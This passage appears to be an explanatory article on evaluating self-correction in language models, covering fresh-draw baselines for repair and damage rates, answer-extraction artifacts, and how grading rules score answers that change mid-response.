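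The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If the second answers are independent attempts, the expected rates are

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{1-\bar p}, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\bar p}$$

where the bars are averages over the questions. These two rates are the fresh-draw baseline. For example, suppose a model has *p* = 0.9 on half the questions and *p* = 0.3 on the other half:

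| | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong, then right | 9% | 21% | 15% |
| Right, then wrong | 9% | 21% | 15% |

The repair rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, and the damage rate is 15/60, or 25%, so accuracy stays at 60%. The model made these repairs without checking anything. Even a long list of repaired answers therefore doesn't prove by itself that the model corrected them by reasoning.

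The baseline has to come from several attempts at each question, because the overall accuracy of 60% can't be used as *p* for every question. That would give a repair rate of 60%, which is far too high. Most wrong answers come from the hard half, where another attempt is also likely to fail. A model that repaired 45% of its errors would then look worse than chance, even though it had beaten the true baseline of 37.5%. If *c* out of *n* attempts at a question are right, *c*(*n* − *c*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of *p*(1 − *p*). It is the chance that, if two different attempts are picked at random, the first is wrong and the second is right. With six right out of ten, it is 24/90, or 27%.

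Chance alone can produce a high repair rate, as a result for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini shows. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the model solve arithmetic puzzles called Game of 24, then criticise and revise its solutions. The paper's percentages fit a set of 98 puzzles, of which o3-mini first solved 85. Revision corrected 11 of the 13 wrong solutions, a repair rate of 85%, but it also made 11 of the 85 correct solutions wrong, so the number solved didn't change. A model with an 87% chance of solving each puzzle would be expected to make about 11 changes in each direction simply by solving them all again. Wan and colleagues didn't measure the chance for each puzzle, so this doesn't prove that o3-mini was just solving them again, but the 85% repair rate is no evidence that it did anything better.

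### Detecting errors and fixing them

A model can also revise some answers and keep others. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the change in accuracy as

$$\text{gain} = (1-A)\,R_w\,r - A\,R_r\,d$$

Here *A* is the initial accuracy, *R<sub>w</sub>* and *R<sub>r</sub>* are the shares of wrong and right answers that the model revises, and *r* and *d* are the repair and damage rates among the revised answers.

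In the example above, revising every answer changes accuracy by 0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0. If the model instead revises 80% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, and each revision is a fresh draw with the same repair and damage rates, the gain is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25, or nine percentage points. So a model can improve its accuracy without being any better at solving the problem the second time, provided it revises wrong answers more often than right ones.

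Detecting errors and fixing them are therefore separate abilities. A model detects errors if it revises wrong answers more often than right ones, and it fixes them if its revisions of wrong answers are correct more often than newly sampled answers to the same questions.

A model that only recognises hard questions can appear to detect its errors. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly overall but only 30% in the harder half, and it revises every answer in that half and none in the other. It then revises 87.5% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, which looks like excellent detection. But if each revision is just a fresh draw, it corrects 30% of the wrong answers it replaces and spoils 70% of the right ones, so the net gain in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.875 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0. To gain accuracy by redrawing, the model has to tell its wrong answers from its right answers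 to the same question.

Detecting wrong answers well may still barely improve accuracy if revision often makes right answers wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated cases, a model is right 74% of the time, corrects 28% of the wrong answers it revises and makes 96% of the right ones it revises wrong. To break even, it would have to revise wrong answers at about ten times the rate of right ones. With a confidence score whose AUROC was 0.80, the largest possible gain in accuracy was about a quarter of a percentage point.

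The number of possible answers also matters. If a question has only two, changing a wrong answer always fixes it, so the reversals on the 2027 question and the car wash puzzle can at most be evidence that the model detected an error. With more answers, the baseline for fixing should exclude the one the model has just rejected. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. If it rejects Sydney and draws again from the other two, it gets Canberra 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of the time.

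### Changes of approach during reasoning

The largest study of spontaneous corrections, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), found that these corrections usually appear in responses with wrong answers. It covered more than a million reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning and, at regular points in the training, sampled eight responses to each problem at each of four temperatures. The tasks were competition mathematics from MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid.

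A trace counted as having a "shift" only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and then a real change of approach, as judged by GPT-4o. A shift differs slightly from self-correction, since a model can change its method before stating any answer. Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces. For the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended on the right answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

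That comparison is badly misleading because it mixes the three tasks. The model shifted on 14% of its Rush Hour traces and almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of all its shifts, which pulls the average down to nearly zero. The figures for mathematics alone are more informative. The last column of this table compares traces from the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it.

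| Model | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Gap in points | Gap within the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1% | 28.2% | −38 | −8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7% | 28.2% | −18 | −5 |

Harder problems therefore account for more than half of the gap in each model, and nearly four-fifths of it in the 7B model, because the models shift most on problems they tend to get wrong anyway.

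The remaining five to eight points don't show that shifting does harm, because a model is more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly. Measuring the effect of a shift would require comparing it with carrying on from the same point in the same attempt. The length limit may also contribute, since the mathematics prompt allowed only 750 tokens and a model that started again halfway through had less room to finish.

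On crosswords, it isn't even clear whether a shift goes with higher or lower accuracy. Traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate in one of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's analyses and 6.2 points less accurate in another, and neither difference was statistically clear once they compared traces from the same clue.

They also looked for "Aha!" moments, which they defined more strictly. A problem qualified only if earlier versions of the model failed on it and rarely shifted, and if the current version's responses with a shift were more accurate than its responses overall. Such moments were rare, and several of the examples printed in the paper are weak. In most of them, only one of eight responses was correct, and it was also the only one with a shift. If shifts and correctness were unrelated, the two would still fall on the same response one time in eight, so a search through thousands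 of problems is bound to find some examples like these.

In one crossword example, the clue is "Shoe liner at home on fish", and the model rejects a wrong path, writes "Re-evaluate as CHARADES" and arrives at INSOLE. The model copied this correction from a worked example in its instructions, which has the same clue, rejected path and wording.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found low accuracy after shifts in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025. On the mathematics problems, it was right in 20% of traces with a shift and 54% of those without. But 54% is far below what R1 normally scores on this test, so something in the set-up, perhaps the length limit, probably lowered its accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model that has enough space to reason.

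### Telling the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then triggered reconsideration themselves. They ran the model once, and then again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." From the numbers of answers that changed, we can work out the repair and damage rates on mathematics:

| Model | First pass | Second pass | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
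| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model corrected its wrong answers at the same rate as it spoiled its right ones. It still gained 8.4 points, because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones and so made about twice as many corrections as new errors. Independent second attempts would have produced equal numbers of corrections and new errors, so its second answers really were better than its first. Llama's second answers were worse than chance.

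The paper's abstract describes triggered reconsideration as a reliable improvement when the model is uncertain. The 8.4-point gain, however, covers all the mathematics responses, not only the uncertain ones. In a somewhat larger set of runs, the gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of responses with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest. Entropy here measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

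Part of that 15.4-point difference could come from detecting bad attempts, even if reconsidering them doesn't help. If high entropy marks an attempt that has gone unusually badly, a fresh attempt at the same problem will do better on average. A control group that makes fresh attempts at problems selected by the same entropy rule would show how much of the difference came from reconsideration.

The second pass also gave the model more computation and another chance to finish within the length limit. A neutral request to answer again would have given it the same advantages without hinting at an error.

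### Refining answers or drawing more of them

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for correction. Its method has a model make eight attempts at a problem and refine each one over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote then picks the final answer. The paper compares this method with a majority vote among eight unrefined attempts, using four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

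The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH-500, from 29.4% with the plain vote to 58.0% with refinement. On 40 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, the same model rose from 17.5% to 32.5%. The other models gained between 2.6 and 6.6 points on MATH-500.

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give both methods the same amount of computing. Both began with eight attempts, but refinement added twelve more calls to the model for each attempt. If eight attempts use eight times as much computing as one, their figures imply that refinement used about 34 times as much as the plain vote for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and about 6 times as much for the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B. A fair test for the smaller model would therefore compare refinement with a vote among roughly 270 attempts.

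They argue that more attempts would add little because a model keeps returning to the same few lines of reasoning. On one set of competition problems, the average number of distinct groups of solutions rose from about 1.2 with two attempts to only 2.5 with 32. This makes it plausible that a larger vote would also fall short, but they measured the variety of solutions, not the accuracy of a larger vote.

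When Bilal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 1.5B revise its answers without writing criticism of them, it still reached 55.6% on MATH-500, so the criticism accounted for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. The rest must have come from the repeated rewriting, the extra computing or answers that were easier to read.

Individual corrections were noisy and sometimes did more harm than good. Voting could hide isolated damage, which is a good reason to use it, but the final score therefore can't show whether any particular correction was sound. In the paper's showcase example, a geometry problem, the model gave the right answer, 28°, before and after every correction, so the score doesn't reflect the errors in its reasoning. The second-round critique of a faulty argument relies on a right angle that isn't in the problem. The replacement argument then wrongly makes the angles at B and C equal, when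 the angles at A and C must be equal because sides AB and BC are.

### Asking a model to review its answer

Prompted revision means asking a model to review its first answer without giving it any new information. The request may suggest that the answer is wrong, so studies that use it don't measure how well models correct themselves without being asked.

The best-known study is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). It found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Some of the gains in earlier work had depended on an answer key that told the model when to revise. A model that revises only answers known to be wrong can't damage any right ones. In the 60% example, the gain formula would then give 15 points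 from fresh draws, without any reasoning.

According to Wan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also found that a vote among independent attempts could outperform revision when both used the same number of responses. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later studies often omit this comparison.

Stav and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the task, and found that revision improved performance on several tasks. This table shows some of their results, and the last two columns are shares of all questions. SAT problems involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

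| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended BBEH | 35.3% | 47.0% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

The SAT results do not look like lucky second draws, which would have damaged as many answers as they repaired. Values that satisfy a formula are hard to find but easy to check by substitution, so a model can detect an answer that fails and keep one that works. On HLE, by contrast, repairs and damage were nearly equal. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones. A model that guessed on every question with about a 12% chance of being right would do much the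 same.

Stav and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero. Repeating the same prompt at that setting gives nearly the same answer, so the baseline repair and damage rates should be close to zero. But a request for review changes the prompt, and any new wording can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. A second pass with a neutral request would have been a better control.

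They also found that BBEH tasks tended to gain more when their answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. But an easily checked answer doesn't guarantee a gain. Anyone can verify a Game of 24 solution by doing the arithmetic, yet in Wan and colleagues' test, criticising and revising its solutions lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 84.7% to 52.0%.

When a wrong answer is hard to recognise, revision can be worse than a fresh draw. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested five models that don't reason at length before answering. Each model answered 1,025 textbook problems in materials science, looked for errors in its solutions and revised them. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if each change were as likely to help as to hurt. The reported accuracy figures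 imply that revision fixed about 14% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 10% of the right ones. Accuracy still fell because the models had started with twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the most common reason was that the model repeated it. The models were therefore poor at both recognizing right answers and detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that checking a solution in this field takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it. The loss was smallest on hard questions, at 1.1 points, and largest on easy ones, at 2.6, where there were more right answers to change.

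Wan and colleagues found that four established revision methods each lowered the average accuracy of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, across five sets of puzzles and competition problems. The methods ranged from a plain request to revise to a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The researchers' own method, which has the model describe the structure of the problem in general terms before solving it again, raised average accuracy from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for R1. However, the description might help the model solve problems even without a first answer to correct. A fresh attempt using the same description would settle the question.

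Both of those models date from early 2025. The two Gemini Pro models in Stav and colleagues' study are newer and gained a little on every task, but they started with high scores on SAT and BBEH, so they had few errors to correct there. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had more room to improve and rose from 60.7% to 82.9% on SAT. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### When only the readability changes

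In Wan and colleagues' results, o3-mini's score on Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to zero with the checklist method. It is hard to believe that a model which had solved 85 puzzles then reasoned incorrectly about every one of them. It seems more likely that the revised replies no longer gave the solution in a form the scoring program could read.

Answer extraction is the step in which a program decides which part of a response is the answer. A response without a readable answer usually counts as wrong, so if only the model's second response has one, the program can record a repair even though the model's reasoning has not changed. Chen and colleagues studied this problem. Some models ran out of tokens before stating an answer, and others copied a placeholder from the instructions where the answer should have been.

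They therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part is the net gain in right answers on questions where both answers are readable. The recovered part adds questions that go from an unreadable answer to a right one, and the lost part subtracts questions that go from a right answer to an unreadable one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice. Among those with two readable answers, three go from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Another 12 go from unreadable to right, and one goes from right to unreadable. Accuracy rises by 1 + 12 − 1 = 12 points, but the content part contributes only one of them.

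Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task, using Gemma 4 12B and versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, readability had a larger effect than changed answers. Readability could also reverse the result. Revision seemed to do harm when the instructions often made it run too long, but after the instructions were repaired, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers and revision seemed to help. The content part was small and barely changed between the two sets of instructions.

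This split can't rule out that a model's answer changed at the same time as it became readable. To test for that, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had already written, added a line such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and allowed only valid letters to follow. For numerical problems, they allowed only digits and number signs. Every response then had a readable answer.

If readability caused the gap between the total change and the content part, forcing a readable answer should shrink the total towards the content part. In the example, the total is 12 points and the content part is 1, a gap of 11 points. If forcing a readable answer reduced the total to 4, it would close 8 of those 11 points, or 73%. Across the 14 combinations tested, the median share of the gap closed was 71%. The whole gap closed in two combinations, but part of it remained in the two with the largest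 effects.

This is good evidence that readability matters, but the check has limits. Forcing a letter is a new request to the model, and a model that had not finished its reasoning may guess. The researchers did not run the check on tasks whose answers are formulas or free text. The content part covers only questions whose answers were readable both times, and these questions may differ from the rest. The researchers also added the rule for excluding unreadable data after seeing the first failures.

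Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Revision raised the models' measured accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and the content part of the gain was exactly zero in all five tests. They conclude that the effect grows with scale, but this conclusion is weak because four of the five tests had too many unreadable answers to pass the rule used for the smaller models. The number of unreadable answers depends heavily on the instructions and the length limit, so a large effect may reflect the set-up rather than the size of the model.

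Readability does not explain every result, however. In MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues attributed only about 3% of the damaged answers and 4% of the repaired ones to extraction. But readability could well explain part of the gains found by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro and by Bilal and colleagues, since both studies used small models and neither separated changed answers from newly readable ones. Separating them is easy because it requires only the responses that a study already has.

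Chen and colleagues found little potential benefit from selective revision when they counted only the readable answers. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence signals were too weak to identify them. The larger models had better signals but changed too few answers for being selective to matter. Only one combination of model and task came close to making selective revision worthwhile.

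### Branching from the first answer

A better test would repeat the correction step by generating many continuations from the same naturally occurring wrong answer. None of the studies above did this, although the method is simple.

A researcher would sample fresh attempts at a question and record how often the first answer is right. They would then cut off some of the attempts that open with a wrong answer, immediately after that answer, and have the model continue each one many times at its usual temperature, without adding "wait" to the text. They would do the same with attempts that open with a right answer, because otherwise a model that reverses every answer would look excellent at correcting itself.

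Take the 60/40 example, in which the model opens with the wrong "No" in 60% of attempts and the right "Yes" in 40%. The results could follow several patterns:

| What the model does after its first answer | Right in the end after "No" | Right in the end after "Yes" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a fresh answer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Defends its answer | 5% | 95% | 41% |
| Reverses three-quarters of its answers, right or wrong | 75% | 25% | 55% |
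| Detects its errors | 75% | 98% | 84% |

If the model draws a new answer at random, its final answer doesn't depend on its first. If it detects errors, it reverses wrong first answers far more often than right ones. The third row has the same 75% repair rate as the fourth but shows no error detection. Accuracy rises in the third row only because the model's first answer is wrong more than half the time.

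Even the last pattern might show only that the model had more tokens to reason with, since a model that opens with "No" has answered before reasoning. The researcher should also run fresh attempts in which the model reasons before it answers, using as many tokens as the corrected responses did. If those are also right 84% of the time, the correction has made up for answering too early but added nothing beyond ordinary reasoning. If a question has more than two possible answers, the researcher should also compare the replacement answers with fresh attempts, leaving out any that give the rejected answer.

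Using many openings with a few continuations each is better than using one opening with hundreds. Twenty wrong openings with twenty continuations each would give 400 results. Four hundred continuations of a single opening would measure its repair rate very precisely, but that opening might contain an unusually helpful phrase. The researcher should use the same procedure to extract answers from all the responses, and count unreadable answers separately.

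The test requires a model that can continue a partly written response. Open models allow this, but chat products generally don't. With a reasoning model, the researcher may have to cut the text off within the hidden reasoning, which is possible only if the developer makes all of that reasoning available.

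## How to score a wrong answer followed by a right one

If a model asked for the capital of Australia first says "Sydney" and ends with "Canberra", its score depends on which answer counts. Researchers need to decide this before they look at any responses, because otherwise they could choose the rule that favors a particular model.

### One set of responses, several scores

Suppose a model answers a question in 100 fresh attempts. It is right throughout in 60, goes from wrong to right in 20 and from right to wrong in 5, and is wrong throughout in the other 15. The common scoring rules differ only in how much credit they give to the two groups that change:

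$$\text{score} = 60 + 20w + 5v$$

Here $w$ is the credit for going from wrong to right and $v$ is the credit for going from right to wrong.

| Rule | $w$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| First answer only | 0 | 1 | 65 |
| No contradiction allowed | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Half credit for a successful correction | 0.5 | 0 | 70 |
| Right answer anywhere in the response | 1 | 1 | 85 |

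Under final-answer scoring, a response counts as correct if its conclusion is correct. This is fair to models without hidden reasoning, which have to draft their answers in view of the user. But a response that opens with a wrong answer loses no points for it, even if people act on that answer.

First-answer scoring measures what a user gets if they stop reading after the first answer. It penalizes models that correct themselves, and it gives full credit to the five responses that start with the right answer but end with a wrong one.

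The no-contradiction rule protects people who skim, and it stops a model from earning credit by naming several candidate answers. Its weakness is that it scores a clearly corrected response the same as one that is wrong throughout. Partial credit avoids this, but somebody has to pick the fraction, and one half is only a convention.

Giving credit for a right answer anywhere in the response is hard to defend, because a model asked for Australia's capital could list every Australian city and get full credit. Some graders still use a rule close to this.

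Suppose a second model rarely changes its answer. It is right throughout in 72 attempts, goes from wrong to right in 2 and from right to wrong in 1, and is wrong throughout in 25.

| Rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 80 | 74 |
| First answer only | 65 | 73 |
| No contradiction allowed | 60 | 72 |
| Half credit | 70 | 73 |

The first model wins under final-answer scoring and loses under the other three rules. With partial credit, the two models tie when 60 + 20*w* = 72 + 2*w*, which gives *w* = 2/3. The first model therefore scores higher if a corrected answer is worth more than two-thirds of a clean one.

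Reporting separate scores for first and final answers, here 65 and 80, avoids having to choose a fraction. However, those two scores don't show how often the model changed its answers. A model with 65 attempts right throughout, 15 corrected and 20 wrong throughout would also score 65 and 80, without ever changing a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the no-contradiction score makes it possible to work out all four counts. Here, they give a repair rate of 57% (20 of 35) and a damage rate of 8% (5 of 65). Attempts with no readable first answer need a separate count, since Chen, Qu and Wang found in *The Calibration Floor* that these can look like corrections.

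### Which rule suits which use

Final-answer scoring suits readers who finish a response before acting, because they get the final answer. In Jo's manual test, someone who read all of the response that opened with "Walk" and ended with advice to drive would have taken the car to the car wash.

Voice assistants and interfaces that show text as the model writes it are different, because some people will stop listening or reading early. If a share *s* of users leave after the first answer, the share who leave with the right one is

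$$s \times \text{first} + (1-s) \times \text{final}$$

For the first model this is 80 − 15*s*, and for the second it is 74 − *s*. They are equal at *s* = 0.43, so the first model serves users better as long as fewer than 43% of them leave early. A product team can measure that share, so it is a better basis for the weights than a guess about how much credit a correction should get.

A program may read only one field of a structured response. If a developer asks for an "answer" field followed by an "explanation" field, any correction will appear in the explanation, which the program doesn't read. First-answer scoring matches this use. The developer can avoid the problem by putting the explanation field first, so that the model reasons before it answers.

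An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as sending emails or deleting files, may act on its first answer before correcting it. The score should then include a penalty for the wrong action. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable formula, although it was designed for answers, not actions. It gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer and −*p* for a wrong one. If the penalty is two points and nobody can undo a wrong action, the first model scores 65 − (2 × 35) = −5 and the second scores 73 − (2 × 27) = 19. If the agent can undo the action, a correction recovers some of the loss, and the gap between the models narrows.

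### What real graders would do

Another language model usually grades tests with free-text answers, following rules in its prompt. Few of these prompts mention answers that the tested model gives and then withdraws, so the verdicts below on such responses are inferences from the prompts' wording.

Wei and colleagues introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose grader marks a response correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. A response that contradicts the reference "in any way", even with a hedge, is marked incorrect. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst, so a response that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect.

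"It's Sydney. Wait, it's Canberra" is also incorrect on a strict reading, because one of its statements contradicts the reference answer. But a grading model could also disregard the withdrawn statement. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. This is good evidence that the grader is reliable on ordinary answers, but weak evidence of how it handles reversals, which are probably rare in such short responses.

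*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the test, lets a response mention several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", and the grader then judges that answer. A response that corrects itself should therefore pass. But the grading prompt isn't entirely consistent, because it still contains the older line that a correct response has no information contradicting the reference. If the grader follows the new line, the 100 attempts in the example would score 80, compared with 60 under the original rule.

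Haas and colleagues changed the rule to deal with models that list guesses. The original prompt marks a response as incorrect if it offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children and doesn't choose one. The new prompt marks a similar response as not attempted, so a model neither gains nor loses much by listing guesses. It is impossible to tell from the published scores how much the change matters, because they graded both sets of questions with the same grader.

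To find the old grader's weak points, they graded each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0 and read the responses whose grades varied most. The patterns they list include approximate numbers, soft refusals and right answers with extra information, but not reversals. A researcher who expects reversals could use the same method by writing a few dozen, grading each one ten times, and checking whether the grader applies any consistent rule to them.

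Other graders fall on both sides:

- The prompt in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), a test of spoken question answering, marks conflicting answers as incorrect but allows hedging if the right answer is included.
- *Cortex* (2026), from October 2026, marks contradictory answers as incorrect. However, its grader receives an answer that an earlier step has already extracted from the response, so that step may have removed the contradiction.
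- In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right one. A response that names both Sydney and Canberra arguably covers Canberra, whichever comes last.
- *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares several graders. One judges the "committed answer". Another awards 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and its prompt ranks stating a false fact below leaving it out. That grader would probably give a corrected response partial credit.

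*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) mostly avoids the problem through its format. Models are instructed to give their reasoning and then a final answer, which OpenAI's o3-mini compares with the answer key. A model can change its answer during the reasoning without affecting its score, as long as it states only one final answer.

| Grader | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Likely score for the 100 attempts |
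|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) | Incorrect | Incorrect | 60 |
| SimpleQA Verified (Haas and colleagues) | Correct | Incorrect | 80 |
| *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* | Incorrect | Incorrect | 60 |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Correct | Possibly correct | 80 to 85 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Correct if the change comes before the final answer | Incorrect if the change comes before the final answer | 80 |

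### First match and last match

When answers are numbers or letters, a simple program often extracts them by searching the response for a pattern, such as "The answer is" followed by a number. If the pattern occurs more than once, the program takes either the first match or the last, and this choice amounts to a scoring rule that the developer may never have thought about.

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program, has offered both rules for the school maths problems in GSM8K. Its strict setting takes the first number after a marker of four hash signs, and its flexible setting takes the last number anywhere in the response. If a model writes the marker and 48, then corrects itself by writing the marker and 24, the strict setting extracts 48 and the flexible one 24.

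Last-match extraction usually agrees with final-answer scoring, but it can fail because of how a correction is worded. A program that takes the last number would wrongly extract 48 from "The answer is 24, not 48" but correctly extract 24 from the less helpful "Not 48. 24."

Using a language model to extract the answer doesn't remove the ambiguity. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked edition of Humanity's Last Exam, uses an extracting model instructed to take the expression in the answer box if there is one, to take the final conclusion otherwise, and to separate multiple answers with commas. If a response put 48 in one box and 24 in a later one, the extractor would probably return "48, 24", which a grader would likely mark wrong. If the same response had used no boxes, the extractor would probably have returned 24, so in this case the model being tested would lose credit for following the format.

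The simplest precaution is to count the matches in each response. The rule matters only when the pattern finds two different answers, and in most tests there should be few enough of these responses for a person to read.

### Second tries with feedback

Teachers have long used scoring schemes that give students credit for a second try. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six schemes from education research to 31 language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. One of them, answer-until-correct, tells the model when its choice is wrong and lets it choose again. The score is

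$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $r$ is the number still left when the model picks the right one. With four options, the model earns 1 on its first try, 2/3 on its second, 1/3 on its third and 0 on its last. On a yes-or-no question a second try earns nothing, which makes sense because the feedback has already given the answer away.

Answer-until-correct tests whether a model can find a better answer each time it is told that its last one was wrong. Self-correction differs because the model has to detect the error itself. Answer-until-correct also never prompts the model to reconsider a right answer.

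The scheme changed the ranking a great deal on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Rank | Answer-until-correct | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.597 | 4 | 0.611 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.393 | 18 | 0.830 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.364 | 20 | 0.291 | 26 |

These scores, like repair rates, should be compared with a chance baseline. If every question has ten options, a model that guesses blindly among the options it hasn't tried scores an average of 4/9 after a wrong first answer. If GPT-5 Nano's first answers were as accurate as under ordinary scoring, blind guessing would have raised its score to 0.597 + 0.403 × 4/9 = 0.78. It scored only 0.61, presumably because it kept repeating rejected answers, since it had the second-lowest rate of changing its answer on this set. The same calculation gives 0.66 for GPT-5.2, which actually scored 0.83,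 so it apparently had useful knowledge about many questions it first got wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer-until-correct score was lower than its ordinary accuracy, which should never happen because a right first answer earns a full point under both rules. The new prompt must have made its first answers worse or harder to read, which is a problem with the scheme itself and may also explain some of the other changes in rank. All the models also ran at their default settings, which may explain why GPT-5.2 had only about half the accuracy of the older GPT-5.

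Of all the schemes, answer-until-correct agreed best with LLM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In a smaller test on grade-school science questions, the rank agreement was 0.79 for ordinary accuracy, 0.86 for answer-until-correct, and 0.89 when the model reviewed its own answer once without feedback. This doesn't prove that users value corrections, because a generally stronger model may both revise better and please users more. Answer-until-correct also raised the median number of input tokens on SuperGPQA from about 1,600 to about 45,700.

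A test has to leave out corrections that follow feedback if the feedback gives away the answer. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five chat products 500 everyday calculation problems and scored each response as right or wrong. When a product made a mistake, they sometimes told it the right value and asked it to calculate again. They rightly excluded these second answers from the scores, since a model could earn the point by copying. They allowed a second chance within the scoring only when a response had too few decimal places, and they asked for more before grading it.

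### Grading the correction itself

A long response may contain dozens of factual claims, only some of them corrected, so a single grade for the whole response is not very informative. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire AI (2026) grade each correction separately. They wanted to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct false claims in its own long answers.

A probe triggers these corrections, rather than the model itself. The probe reads the model's activations as the model writes and flags claims that are probably false. In a separate context, the model then sees its text presented as a student's work, with the flagged claim marked. It has to write a short continuation that maintains, corrects or retracts the claim. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the result using web search.

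| Original claim | What the continuation does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| False | Replaces it with the right fact and adds no new error | Fixed |
| False | Replaces it with the right fact but adds a new error | New Incorrect |
| False | Tries to change it but leaves an error in place | Failed Fix |
| False | Withdraws it without offering a replacement | Retracted |
| False | Defends it | Incorrect Maintain |
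| True | Keeps it | Stable |
| True | Changes or withdraws it | Unstable |

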